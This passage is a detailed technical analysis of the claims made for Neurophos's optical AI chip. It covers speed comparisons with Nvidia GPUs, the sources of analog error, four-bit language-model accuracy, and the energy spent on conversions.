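Reports of a single core complicate this explanation. TechSpot reports one core on each first-generation die, which leaves room for two in the package. But TechRadar's *This startup, backed by Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing* (2026) describes a single core per chip, and Tom's Hardware quotes Bowen to the same effect. If "chip" means the whole T100, one core must supply all 470 POPS, and a factor of four is unexplained. That factor would be eight if the core also used half its readings to recover the signs of its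 results.

The company's server fits the lower rating better. According to xpu.pub, Neurophos is pre-selling a T100 server, shown in renderings with eight OPUs, and quotes 2,000 POPS in FP4 at 10 kilowatts. That is 250 POPS per OPU, close to the lower rating of 235, whereas eight OPUs at 470 POPS would deliver 3,760. The server's power use also fits the lower rating better, since eight 675-watt modules would use 5.4 kilowatts and leave 4.6 for the rest of the server, while eight modules at one to two kilowatts each would use 8 to 16. The T100 name therefore seems to cover two ratings, and a buyer would need to ask which one applies.

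### The published claims

The oldest figure is the seed-round roadmap's target of more than 1,000 POPS (1 million TOPS). eeNews Europe's *Optical AI chip startup Neurophos raises $7.2m, joins Silicon Catalyst* compared this with 4,000 TOPS for Nvidia's H100 GPU. A summary of Anastasi In Tech's 2026 video *This Breakthrough Could Kill the GPU Race* gives a higher figure of 1.2 million TOPS for a single unit, which does not match the rating of any OPU that Neurophos has announced.

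| Date | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Roadmap to more than 1,000 POPS | eeNews Europe |
| 2025 | 234 POPS; one chip does the work of 100 GPUs with 1% of the energy | TechRadar |
| January 2026 | Up to 100 times the performance and energy efficiency of leading chips | Press release, on the site of MetaVC Partners |
| January 2026 | 235 POPS at 675 W | TechCrunch |
| January 2026 | "50x over Blackwell" in energy efficiency and raw speed | Bowen, to TechCrunch |
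| Early 2026 | 470 POPS at 1 to 2 kW, about 10 times a Rubin GPU | TechSpot |
| February 2026 | Eight-OPU server: 2,000 POPS at 10 kW | xpu.pub |
| February 2026 | 1,200 POPS per unit | Anastasi In Tech |
| March 2026 | 50 times Blackwell's compute density and energy efficiency | daily.dev |
| August 2026 | Two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than the best GPUs | Deep Tech Week |

Blackwell and Rubin are successive generations of Nvidia GPUs. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, and Rubin is the newer of the two.

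### The lead over Nvidia's B200

Neurophos compares its chip's 235 POPS at 675 watts with the B200's 9 POPS at 1,000 watts. That works out to 348 TOPS per watt for Neurophos and 9 for the B200, so the Neurophos chip would be 39 times as efficient and 26 times as fast. Anastasi In Tech puts the efficiency advantage at roughly 30 times, which is too low for those numbers.

The efficiency gain matters more because it makes the speed usable. Bowen told TechCrunch that a chip made 100 times faster uses 100 times more power unless its efficiency improves. A 235-POPS chip with the B200's efficiency would draw about 26 kilowatts, far too much for a single module in an ordinary server.

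The 9 POPS figure for the B200 is correct, though Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" rating twice as high. If a model's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, typically half of the weights in each small group, the GPU can skip those multiplications. A sparse rating counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, while a "dense" rating counts only those it performs. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* lists 9 petaFLOPS dense and 18 sparse in FP4, at 1,000 watts. Nvidia's page for the DGX B200, a server with eight of these GPUs, lists 72 and 144 petaFLOPS, which is the same per GPU.

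Neurophos used the dense figure, which is fair because the company's formula counts every element in the array and most models do not have the pattern of zeros that the sparse figure requires. For a model that does, the advantage would shrink to about 19 times in efficiency and 13 times in speed.

Dividing a GPU's speed by its power alone can also mislead, because a server's other parts draw power too. The DGX B200 draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, and delivers 5 TOPS per watt. If Neurophos meets its own power target, the eight-OPU server would deliver 200 TOPS per watt, 40 times as many, so it would keep its advantage when whole servers are compared. This comparison doesn't show whether the optics and converters can fit within that target.

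The comparison also depends heavily on the four-bit format. xpu.pub lists the whole Neurophos server at 1.6 petaFLOPS in FP16, less than the 2.25 that Lenovo lists for a single B200. If that figure is right, the optical core probably contributes little or nothing to sixteen-bit work.

Bowen's "50x over Blackwell" roughly matches the T100's 470 POPS, which is 52 times the B200's rating, but not the 235 POPS in the TechCrunch article that quotes him. The T100 would also be 50 times as efficient only if it drew no more than about 1,040 watts, near the bottom of its quoted range. At two kilowatts, it would be 26 times as efficient. The IEEE Spectrum article that daily.dev summarizes applies the same multiple to compute density, or operations per unit of chip area. That is a different claim, because a small chip can have a high density without being fast.

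The "100x" claim is harder to justify. To meet it against a B200, the T100 would have to deliver 900 POPS at 1,000 watts, almost twice its top rating. The claim is easier to justify against the older H100, listed at 4,000 TOPS in the eeNews Europe article. The T100 would be about 118 times as fast. But the H100 figure counts sparsity and is for an eight-bit format, because the H100 has no FP4 mode. The efficiency gain over a 700-watt H100 would still be below 100 times, at between 41 and 82 times.

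Claims that use "GPUs" as a unit have the same weakness. Space Capital, one of the company's investors, equates a chip of more than 1,000 POPS with a thousand GPUs, or about 1 POPS per GPU. The 2025 claim equates a 234-POPS chip with 100 GPUs, or about 2.3 POPS per GPU. By Nvidia's dense FP4 rating, 1,000 POPS equals about 111 B200s. The "1 percent of the energy" in the 2025 claim must mean 1 percent of what all 100 GPUs use, since Bowen described the chips at the time as 100 times more efficient. If it meant 1 percent of a single GPU's energy, the chips would be 10,000 times more efficient.

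### One Rubin GPU and a rack of 72

The T100's other benchmark is Rubin. Nvidia rates one Rubin GPU at 50 petaFLOPS of FP4 for inference and 35 for training, and specifies in footnotes that the 50 is sparse and the 35 is dense. The peak-throughput formula confirms the dense figure. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Rubin has 224 processing blocks that each perform 32,768 FP4 MACs per clock cycle, and its clock is 25 percent faster than Blackwell's 1.90 GHz. Counting two operations per MAC, 2 × 224 × 32,768 × 2.375 GHz comes to 34.9 petaFLOPS.

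So Rubin performs about 7.3 million MACs per cycle, seven times as many as the optical array, but the array's clock is about 24 times as fast. A single array at 56 GHz would therefore have only 3.4 times Rubin's throughput. The rest of the claimed lead comes from the unexplained factor of four.

At 470 POPS, the T100's speed would be 9.4 times Rubin's sparse rating, which is evidently the source of "10 times". It would be 13 times the dense rating, so the company's claim is slightly low by that measure. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts Rubin's power at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, which is indeed similar to the T100's range of one to two kilowatts.

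Tom's Hardware turned this into a much larger claim, reporting that the OPU is ten times more powerful than the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The rack is rated at 3,600 petaFLOPS sparse and 2,520 dense. One T100 would have 13 percent of the sparse rating and 19 percent of the dense one. The claim of similar power consumption also makes sense only in comparison with a single GPU, because the rack's GPUs together draw about 130 kilowatts.

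Xpu.pub's comparison is sound, but it uses a rack from the previous generation. It compares the eight-OPU server's 2,000 petaFLOPS with 720 for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Exxact, which sells these systems, lists 1,440 for the same rack, so 720 is the dense figure. The Neurophos server would be 2.8 times as fast as that rack but slower than the Rubin rack, and it would use far less power than either.

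These are the main comparisons, all with dense FP4 ratings for Nvidia:

| Neurophos product | Nvidia product | Speed advantage | Efficiency advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip: 235 POPS, 675 W | B200: 9 POPS, 1 kW | 26× | 39× |
| T100: 470 POPS, 1–2 kW | B200: 9 POPS, 1 kW | 52× | 26–52× |
| T100: 470 POPS, 1–2 kW | Rubin GPU: 35 POPS, about 1.8 kW | 13× | 12–24× |
| Server: 2,000 POPS, 10 kW | DGX B200: 72 POPS, 14.3 kW | 28× | 40× |

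The drop from B200 to Rubin matters because Neurophos does not expect to ship before 2028, when it will face newer GPUs still.

### What "exaflop-scale" describes

An exaflop is 1,000 POPS, and the T100 reaches only 470 POPS at its higher rating, so the "exaflop-scale" chips in the funding headline do not include the first product unless "scale" is taken loosely. The eight-OPU server reaches about two exaflops, but any three T100s at the higher rating would also exceed one exaflop.

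A single chip that reaches 1,000 POPS is a longer-term goal, and in 2025 TechRadar still described it as a future model. At 56 GHz, one array would need about 2,990 elements on a side to reach that figure without any extra factor, or about 1,490 with the factor of four that the T100's rating implies. Bowen has said the projection system could light arrays several thousand elements wide, so the goal is at least consistent with the design.

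The word "exascale" also sounds more impressive here than it should, because it became familiar from supercomputers, which are rated on 64-bit arithmetic. Four-bit arithmetic is far easier. Nvidia rates one Rubin GPU at 33 teraFLOPS in its 64-bit format, about a thousandth of its dense FP4 speed. At four bits, 29 Rubin GPUs already reach one exaflop, and a full rack reaches two and a half.

### Peak, simulated and measured speed

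Every figure in the tables above is a peak rating or a ratio of two peak ratings, and Neurophos's peak ratings are for hardware that is still planned.

Simulations are somewhat stronger evidence because they can include effects that the formula leaves out, such as noise and optical loss. In 2025 Neurophos claimed that end-to-end simulations validated its performance, TechRadar reported. Space Capital attributes the figure of over 1,000 POPS to simulations based on the company's existing optical elements. The value of these simulations depends on how well the simulated parts match the real ones, and neither account gives the assumptions used.

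Neurophos has not published a measured throughput for an OPU. Deep Tech Week reports a first "compute demonstration with a metasurface array" but gives no speed, array size or power. In early 2026, TechSpot said the proof-of-concept chip was still being built, while TechRadar said engineers were testing it. Both said the chip was meant to check the claimed compute density and power.

SiliconANGLE nevertheless reported that the company's prototype chips deliver up to 100 times the performance of existing processors. It probably misread the press release, which uses the present tense for what the OPU "delivers". A prototype 100 times as fast as a B200 would be nearly twice as fast as the planned product.

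Nvidia's ratings are also peak figures, but its customers can run their own models on the hardware. Nvidia cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks from early 2026 in which Blackwell systems ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, for about two cents per million tokens. Nvidia says that is a fifth of the cost at launch and credits software improvements, which did not change the chip's peak rating.

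## How accurate an optical multiplication can be

The T100's 470-POPS rating counts the multiplications and additions it should perform each second, regardless of their accuracy. An optical array gets its answers by measuring light, so unlike a digital multiplier, it can give slightly different answers when it repeats a calculation. The speed is useful only if a language model still works with those errors.

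### Sources of error

| Source | What happens | How it would show in a test | Can calibration remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon shot noise | Photons reach the detector at random | Repeated readings scatter, more widely for bright outputs | No |
| Detector and amplifier noise | Heat moves electrons at random in the receiver | Readings scatter even with the laser off | No, apart from a steady offset |
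| Imprecise weights | An element passes a little too much or too little light | The same error returns whenever that element is in use | Mostly, if the element has fine enough settings |
| Crosstalk | Signals leak between channels, or from one vector into the next | An output changes when only a neighbor's input changes | Mostly, while the leakage stays constant |
| Drift | Temperature, aging or movement alters the device | Errors grow in the hours after calibration | Only for a while |
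| Converter rounding | DACs and ADCs have a limited number of levels | Readings fall on evenly spaced values | No, though a better choice of range reduces it |

A tester can separate many of these errors by running one multiplication thousands of times. Averaging the readings cancels the random noise, and calibration may correct much of the error that remains. Repeating the test a day later reveals drift, which the low-*Q* resonators in the Neurophos design should reduce.

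Calibration can make optical multiplication much more accurate. In *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how their modulators and electronics distorted signals of different frequencies, then adjusted the inputs in advance to compensate. At 40 billion values per second, this cut the typical error from 6.0 to 1.6 percent.

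*Large-Scale Optical Hardware for Neural Network Inference Acceleration* (Bernstein, 2024) describes what is probably the experiment closest to the Neurophos layout. The system sent vectors of about 1,000 inputs through open space onto an array of weights. After calibration, it recognized 96.7 percent of handwritten digits, or 97.3 percent with some fine-tuning of the weights, compared with 97.9 percent for a digital computer. But handwritten digits are an easy test, and the system's display devices and camera ran far slower than 56 GHz.

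### Effective bits at high speed

Engineers express analog accuracy as an effective number of bits. In *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2023), Garg, Lou and colleagues define this as the resolution of an ideal analog-to-digital converter whose rounding error equals the analog noise. They simulated an image-recognition network with thermal noise, then with rounding to the same number of effective bits. The network was nearly as accurate in one case as in the other, except at very low precision. Testing a network digitally at low bit widths is therefore a reasonable first guide to how it will cope with analog noise.

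Accuracy falls as the clock speeds up. Zhou and colleagues report 8 bits at 10 billion values per second, 7 at 40 billion and 6 at 128 billion. The earlier optical systems in their comparison reached between 3 and 6 bits at 10 to 106 billion values per second. Based on these results, a good modulator at 56 GHz might reach between 6 and 7 bits.

That estimate is generous for two reasons. One is that Zhou and colleagues count bits as log₂(1/*σ*) + 1, where *σ* is the typical error as a fraction of full scale. Garg and colleagues' definition gives about 1.8 fewer bits for the same error. By that definition, the 4.0 percent error at 128 billion values per second amounts to 3.9 bits, and the 1.7 percent error at 40 billion amounts to 5.1 bits.

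Zhou and colleagues also had an easier readout, because they added up the products over time on a slow detector and did not need a fast ADC. The Neurophos array adds its products in space and, at 56 GHz, has to read 1,024 new answers every 18 trillionths of a second. ADCs that fast typically deliver around five or six effective bits.

### Reading an 18-bit answer with a fast converter

If the weights and inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 15, the largest possible product is 225, and the largest sum of 1,024 products is 230,400, which takes 18 bits to hold exactly. The equivalent sums take 17 bits in INT4 and 19 in FP4. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) point out in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that digital chips usually keep such sums in wide registers.

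An 8-bit ADC has only 256 levels. Spread over the whole range, they are 900 apart, so answers of 1,000 and 1,300 give the same reading. "FP4" therefore means different things on the two kinds of chip. Both start with four-bit numbers, but the optical chip also rounds the sum before the electronics can use it.

The actual loss is smaller because positive and negative products mostly cancel. With random weights and inputs between −7 and 7, the extreme sums are ±50,176, but the typical size of a sum is only about 600. A designer can narrow the ADC's range to ±2,400, which puts the 256 levels about 19 apart instead of 392. The ADC then clips sums outside that range, which are fewer than one in 10,000 in this example. Real models produce more outliers than random numbers do, so the designer has to balance clipping errors against rounding errors.

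Scaling blocks of numbers separately also helps. Suppose the weights in one block run up to 6 and those in another only up to 0.06. If both blocks share a scaling factor, every weight in the second block rounds to zero in FP4. With its own factor of 0.01, the second block can use FP4's full set of values. Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, has one scaling factor for every 16 values and another for the whole matrix.

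*Characterizing the Impact of NVFP4 Quantization for Low-Power Edge AI Deployment* (2026) tested FP4 on activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of a network to the next. Accuracy collapsed in most of the models with plain FP4. Adding NVFP4's two levels of scaling recovered much of the loss in several image-recognition models, and retraining gave the best results.

An optical array cannot easily copy this method. A digital chip can rescale the subtotal from each block of 16 before adding it to the rest, but in the optical core the light from all 1,024 elements in a row combines at the detector. Reading the blocks separately would take 64 conversions per output and lose most of the benefit of a large array. Neurophos could instead build the scaling factors into the weights and inputs, but then the elements and modulators would need much finer control than four bits. The electronics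 can easily apply a single factor for each row or each input vector after the reading. Neurophos has not said which approach the T100 uses.

### The photon limit

Shot noise sets a minimum amount of light for each answer. If a detector receives *N* photons on average, the count typically varies by √*N*. To resolve *L* levels, that variation should be no larger than one level at full brightness:

√*N* = *N* / *L*, so *N* = *L*²

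Resolving 256 levels takes 65,536 detected photons per output, or 64 per MAC, since each output adds up 1,024 products. Resolving 64 levels takes 4,096 photons per output, or 4 per MAC. Each extra bit of precision needs four times as much light.

This is a lenient standard, since a reading at full brightness would fall within half a level of the correct value only about 38 percent of the time. Reducing shot noise to the size of the ADC's rounding error takes 12 times as many photons, or 768 per MAC for 256 levels. The reference wave in Neurophos's 2024 patent application would also add shot noise to every reading, including those near zero.

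Neural networks may need less light than this. Garg and colleagues, most of whom worked at the optical-computing start-up Luminous, simulated networks with shot noise as the only error. They allowed an accuracy loss of up to 2 percent and varied the precision from layer to layer. ResNet50, an image model, needed 2.7 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule) of light per MAC, or about 18 photons at a wavelength of 1.3 micrometers. BERT, a small language model, needed 1.6 attojoules, or about 10 photons.

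At 64 photons per MAC, one array running at 56 GHz needs a little over half a watt of light at its detectors, not counting any losses on the way, so shot noise is unlikely to rule out the chip. Amplifier noise and the converters are probably harder problems at that speed.

### Language models in digital four-bit arithmetic

On digital chips, language models tolerate four-bit arithmetic fairly well, though the loss depends on the model and the task. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, a report from Nvidia, tested models with and without extra training. The training, called distillation, teaches the four-bit model to reproduce the original's output probabilities. These are their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition:

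| Model | 16-bit | NVFP4, simple rounding | NVFP4, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49 billion parameters) | 46.0% | 32.3% | 45.6% |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7 billion) | 63.5% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Nemotron Nano V2 (9 billion) | 71.1% | 69.8% | 71.5% |

The first model lost almost a third of its mathematics score but only 0.6 points on a test of following instructions, so an average over easy tasks can hide a serious loss. The third model's attention layers and its first and last two layers stayed at 16 bits, which helped its results.

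Other 2026 results fall within a similar range. In *OSFP4*, simple rounding of the weights and activations lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on four tests from 79.2 to 75.7 percent. *ARCQuant* reports almost no loss with a more careful method on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. *Replay the Curvature* tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with only its weights in NVFP4. GPTQ, a widely used rounding method, kept 98.8 percent of the 16-bit score with one setting and 96.3 percent with another, and the paper's own method did better with both settings.

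Much of the error comes from the gaps between FP4's largest values. *Four Over Six* (2025) traces most of the degradation in its tests of Llama-3.1-8B to numbers that scale to around 5, which must be rounded to either 4 or 6.

### Language models with analog noise

Analog arrays do worse unless the model is adapted. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of electronic memory arrays, which store weights as conductances. Their devices drift differently from optical ones, but they have the same problems with converters and with adding many products before each reading.

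Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on 512-by-512 arrays with 6-bit ADCs. One day after programming, its average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks had fallen from 74.4 to 27.0 percent, barely better than guessing. The drop came from converter rounding combined with errors in the stored weights, which had an effective precision of about four bits.

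The researchers then raised the score to 72.2 percent without retraining. Their method removes the constant part of the inputs and mixes the numbers in a fixed way that the electronics can undo. The mixing spreads unusually large values over many channels, so the ADC's levels cover the remaining values more finely. It adds less than 1 percent to the number of operations. The scores of smaller language models recovered less.

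The simulation used eight-bit inputs, but Neurophos rates the T100 with four-bit numbers. Karfakis and Gupta also tested an image model, ViT-B/16, with four-bit converters at both the input and the output. Even with their method, its accuracy was about 74 percent, compared with 84.6 percent at full precision.

Mixing reduces accuracy in some digital tests. *ARCQuant* found that a similar technique made Llama 3.1-8B less accurate in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, because it interferes with the small blocks that already confine the outliers. A model prepared for NVFP4 may therefore need different preparation for an optical chip.

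The main alternative is noise-aware training, which adds simulated hardware errors while the model learns. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ViT-Tiny, a small image model. The paper also tested a version that trains the model to keep its attention (how it weights different parts of the input) close to that of the noise-free original.

| Simulated noise level | Without noise-aware training | With noise-aware training | With attention matching as well |
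|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86.3% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| 0.10 | 64.3% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 0.15 | 10.1% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| 0.20 | 2.1% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The unadapted model loses little accuracy at the lowest noise level but is almost useless at three times that level. An optical chip that was slightly noisier than planned could therefore lose a lot of accuracy. Yao and colleagues found that errors build up from layer to layer and distort attention most in the last few layers.

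In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel and colleagues report that noise-aware training brought the language models Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to about the accuracy of digital versions with four-bit weights and eight-bit activations. When Karfakis and Gupta reproduced the setup, the training raised Phi-3-mini's score from 72.9 to 79.7 percent and Llama-3.2-1B's from 36.4 to 45.5 percent. But the training uses billions of tokens of text, so the OPU would hardly be a "drop-in replacement" for a GPU if customers had to repeat it for every new model.

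Drift makes training harder because it can change the noise the model was trained to tolerate. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) extends the training to noise that varies over time, for example with temperature. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) found that diffusion language models, which refine many tokens over several rounds, degrade more gradually under weight errors than the usual language models, which commit to one token at a time.

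### Higher precision from several passes

A four-bit array can multiply eight-bit numbers by splitting each into two four-bit halves. For example, 183 is 11 × 16 + 7, and 90 is 5 × 16 + 10. Their product takes four small multiplications:

183 × 90 = (11 × 5) × 256 + (11 × 10 + 7 × 5) × 16 + 7 × 10 = 14,080 + 2,320 + 70 = 16,470

The speed falls to a quarter, so 470 POPS would become about 118. Sixteen-bit integers have four parts each and need 16 multiplications, which leaves 29 POPS. GPUs slow down less. The B200's rating falls only to a quarter between FP4 and FP16, so the T100's 52-fold speed advantage over it would shrink to about 13-fold at 16 bits.

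Noise is a more serious obstacle. If the array reads 11 × 5 as 56 instead of 55, the final answer is wrong by 256, more than three times the contribution of 7 × 10. The array must read the product of the leading parts almost exactly, or the later passes add nothing useful. Zhou and colleagues used the same method in a simulation, building 16-bit products from four 8-bit ones, and noted that the noise must be low enough for a 16-bit result. They expect their slow readout to keep the noise that low, but the fast readout in the Neurophos design makes this much harder.

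With four-bit weights and eight-bit inputs, the combination in the *Analog Foundation Models* comparison, only the inputs would need splitting, which would take two passes and halve the speed. Splitting the weights as well takes more hardware or time, because it requires either twice as many elements or a change of weights between passes.

The chip can also repeat the same multiplication and average the readings. Four repetitions halve the random noise and add about one effective bit, at a quarter of the speed. Two extra bits take 16 repetitions. Averaging does not correct a wrong weight or a steady leak between channels. Garg and colleagues suggest repeating only in the layers that need it. In their simulations, this cut energy use by up to 89 percent for image models such as ResNet50 and by 24 percent for BERT.

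### What Neurophos has promised

EE Times reported 8-bit precision in 2024, but the T100 is rated in FP4 and INT4. The drop could reflect the difficulty of reaching eight bits or the industry's move to four-bit formats.

FP4 also requires a more accurate analog element than INT4, the other four-bit format. INT4 needs 16 evenly spaced settings. FP4 has fewer distinct values, but they sit on a grid of 25 evenly spaced positions from −6 to 6.

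The four-bit rating does not specify how accurately the T100 reads its sums. Neurophos does not appear to have published an effective number of bits at 56 GHz or a measured accuracy for any language model. The most useful test would be to run the same model on a GPU in FP4 and on an OPU, then compare scores on difficult tasks such as competition mathematics.

The 1.6 petaFLOPS in FP16 that xpu.pub lists for the company's server also needs checking. The significant digits of an FP16 number take 11 bits, which can be split into three parts of up to four bits each, so multiplying two such numbers takes nine passes. At that rate, a server that reaches 2,000 petaFLOPS in FP4 would in theory reach about 220 in FP16, well over 100 times the listed figure. The most likely explanation is that the server does its FP16 work in ordinary electronics. The figure is unlikely to be a misprint for 1.6 exaFLOPS,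 because that would be 80 percent of the FP4 speed.

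## Where the electricity goes

Converting data between electrical signals and light uses most of an OPU's energy, as TechSpot reports, and the optical core uses little. Meeting the target of 235 POPS at 675 watts therefore depends on how much energy each conversion takes and how many multiplications the chip performs per conversion.

### Why large arrays save energy

An *N*-by-*N* array performs *N*² MACs for every *N* input and *N* output conversions, so:

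conversion energy per MAC = (energy of one input conversion + energy of one output conversion) / *N*

Doubling the array's width halves the conversion energy per MAC. In *From invisibility cloaks to AI chips*, Bowen similarly argues that smaller modulators let a chip do "way more math in the optics domain" before it has to convert the results.

*Analog, In-memory Compute Architectures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the most detailed published analysis, and it comes from Neurophos. Bowen, the lead author, lists the company's former office in Durham, North Carolina, as an address. The co-authors, including Regev, worked at Duke and at a California company called AlephZero.

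For eight-bit values, Bowen and colleagues estimate 0.25 picojoules for an ADC, 0.01 for a DAC and 0.01 for the light. The modulator uses the most energy, about 7 picojoules per value in current devices, which they assume will fall to 0.5. One input and one output conversion together take 7.27 picojoules with current modulators, or 0.77 with the improved ones. The table shows these totals divided by *N*, in femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule).

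| Array | Energy per MAC, current modulators | Energy per MAC, improved modulators |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 114 fJ | 12 fJ |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 7.1 fJ | 0.75 fJ |

Bernstein puts a digital eight-bit MAC at 25 femtojoules. With current modulators, the 64-wide array uses more than four times that on conversion alone, while the 1,024-wide array uses less than a third of it. Conversion energy per MAC equals the digital figure at a width of about 290 elements. The energy argument for Neurophos is that earlier optical arrays were too small to make up for the energy used in conversion, and a 1,024-wide array should be large enough. The improved modulators would weaken this argument somewhat, because even a 64-wide array would then use less energy than the digital circuit.

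Neurophos went further in its seed-round announcement, saying this relationship made its processor "hundreds of times more energy efficient than alternatives," according to GoPhotonics' *Neurophos Receives $7.2M in Seed Funding to Propel Breakthrough in Metamaterials*. But 1,024 is only 16 times 64, and about 26 times the width of 40 that Bowen and colleagues consider typical of silicon photonics, so the rest of a hundredfold gain would have to come from something other than width.

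### Keeping the array full

These savings require a full array. Bowen and colleagues point out that the *N* in the formula is the width of the array or of the matrix, whichever is smaller. When a 1,024-wide array holds a single 128-wide matrix, conversion energy per MAC is eight times as high as in a full array if the chip can switch off the idle converters, and 64 times if it can't.

Narrow matrices are common in image recognition. In two of the networks that Bowen and colleagues analyzed, DenseNet201 and GoogLeNet, the typical layer's weight matrix is only 128 wide on one side. Language models suit the array better. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix fills 16 tiles exactly, but a 2,560-by-2,560 matrix needs nine tiles and has only enough weights to fill 6.25, leaving 31 percent of the capacity idle.

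The array also has to reuse its weights. If *L* input vectors pass through before the weights change, the energy of setting each weight adds a third term:

energy per MAC = input conversion / *N* + output conversion / *N* + setting one weight / *L*

Bowen and colleagues' figures imply that setting one element of a large array takes about 50 femtojoules. If the weights change after every vector, all of that energy is added to each MAC. This is twice Bernstein's figure for the whole digital operation, and enlarging the array doesn't reduce it. If 100 vectors share the weights, the addition falls to about half a femtojoule per MAC. Fetching the weights from memory takes additional energy.

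### How far to trust the 2023 model

Bowen and colleagues modeled the "4F" processor from Neurophos's early patent applications, which uses lenses to perform convolutions. They compared it with a conventional processor, a digital chip that computes close to its memory, and a 40-by-40 silicon photonic array. They calculated that the photonic array would be roughly ten times as efficient as the digital in-memory chip, and the 4F system roughly ten times as efficient as the photonic array. A more detailed simulation, which counted the operations in each cycle, showed the same trend as their formulas.

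Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) has the same basic dimensions as the modeled digital in-memory chip. The model predicts about 5 TOPS per watt for that chip, but the published figures for the TPU are 0.3 to 2, so the prediction is between 2.5 and 17 times too high. Bowen and colleagues attribute the gap to their simplified treatment of digital multiplication and of moving data within the array. An optical chip has different overheads, but a model this simple could easily omit some of those too.

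The DAC figure also looks too low. Its cited source is a 10-bit converter that draws 27 milliwatts at 1.6 billion samples per second, or 17 picojoules per sample. Bowen and colleagues' own rule is that removing one bit cuts the energy to a quarter, which gives about 1 picojoule at eight bits, a hundred times their figure. A newer manufacturing process and leaving out the power that the converter delivers to its load would explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

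The model also fits the T100 poorly because it describes a slower machine. In its results for the 4F system, computation uses less energy than memory, whereas TechSpot reports that conversion uses the most. Higher energy use for conversion makes sense in a design that sends in vectors at 56 GHz, because very fast converters generally use more energy per sample than slow ones of the same resolution. They also need amplifiers fast enough to keep up, which Bowen and colleagues' list of component energies omits.

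### The budget for one pair of conversions

The 675-watt target allows a direct test. If the 235 POPS comes from two 1,024-wide arrays at 56 GHz, the chip makes 2 × 1,024 × 56 billion input conversions per second, and the same number of output conversions. That is about 115 trillion pairs per second:

675 W / 115 trillion pairs per second = 5.9 picojoules per pair

If the second factor of two comes from something other than a second array, the number of conversions still doubles, so the result is the same. At the T100's higher rating of 470 POPS, each pair can use at most 4.4 picojoules at one kilowatt and 8.7 at two.

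Those 5.9 picojoules have to cover a driver and a transimpedance amplifier as well as the DAC, modulator and ADC. The driver strengthens the DAC's voltage enough to operate the modulator, and the transimpedance amplifier turns the detector's tiny current into a voltage that the ADC can measure. Neurophos' job advertisement for a *Senior Manager of Board Design* mentions the amplifiers, the fast DACs and ADCs, and the chips that drive the lasers. The 5.9 picojoules also have to cover the lasers, on-chip memory and control circuits if the 675 watts includes them.

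The ADC alone could use a large share of the budget. In 2018, IBM engineers presented an eight-bit ADC, made on a 14-nanometer process, that ran at 24 to 72 billion samples per second and used 2.0 to 3.3 picojoules per sample. That is 34 to 56 percent of the budget, and 8 to 13 times the 0.25 picojoules in the 2023 model. At its highest signal frequencies, the IBM converter delivered a little under five effective bits, so it would also digitize sums of 1,024 products rather coarsely.

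Neurophos may be planning to use a much newer process. In a job advertisement for a *Staff Analog Layout Engineer*, it asks for experience with finished designs in N3 or N2, two of the most advanced processes of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and for knowledge of ADC and DAC layout. Smaller transistors would reduce the energy used by the converters' digital parts, but they would help the analog parts less because those still have to overcome thermal noise. In another advertisement, for a vice president of chip design, Neurophos asks for experience with optical interfaces above 50 billion symbols per second, which fits a vector rate of 56 GHz.

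The modulator's energy use is harder to estimate. A device that sends ordinary digital data at 0.9 picojoules per bit would use about 7 picojoules for an eight-bit value and 3.6 for a four-bit value. At 7 picojoules, modulation alone would exceed the entire budget and draw about 800 watts across the chip. An analog modulator sets the whole value in one step, so it might need no more energy than a single digital bit. The budget is achievable only if this is at least roughly true.

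Handling negative numbers could reduce the energy budget further. Bowen and colleagues double every conversion term in their model because an optical processor needs extra operations to recover signs. If the OPU also needs twice as many conversions, and its 235 POPS counts only finished answers, 2.9 picojoules are available for each physical pair of conversions. The IBM converter would then use between two-thirds and slightly more than all of that budget.

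SiliconANGLE reports that Neurophos has demonstrated more than 300 TOPS per watt "in early tests". At that efficiency, a 1,024-wide array could use 6.8 picojoules per pair of conversions, but a 64-wide array could use only 0.43, much less than the IBM ADC uses for a single sample. A small test array is therefore unlikely to have reached 300 TOPS per watt with fast converters included. The figure may be a projection for the full-size array, since it is close to the planned chip's 348, or it may cover only the optics.

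### How much power the lasers need

The light that reaches the detectors accounts for a small share of the electricity. At a wavelength of 1,550 nanometers, the 65,536 photons needed to resolve 256 levels carry 8.4 femtojoules, or about 0.48 watts for one array.

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) proposed a free-space system that could, in theory, use less than one attojoule (a thousandth of a femtojoule) per MAC. The calculation above comes to about 8 attojoules per MAC, while the whole 675-watt chip would use about 5,700.

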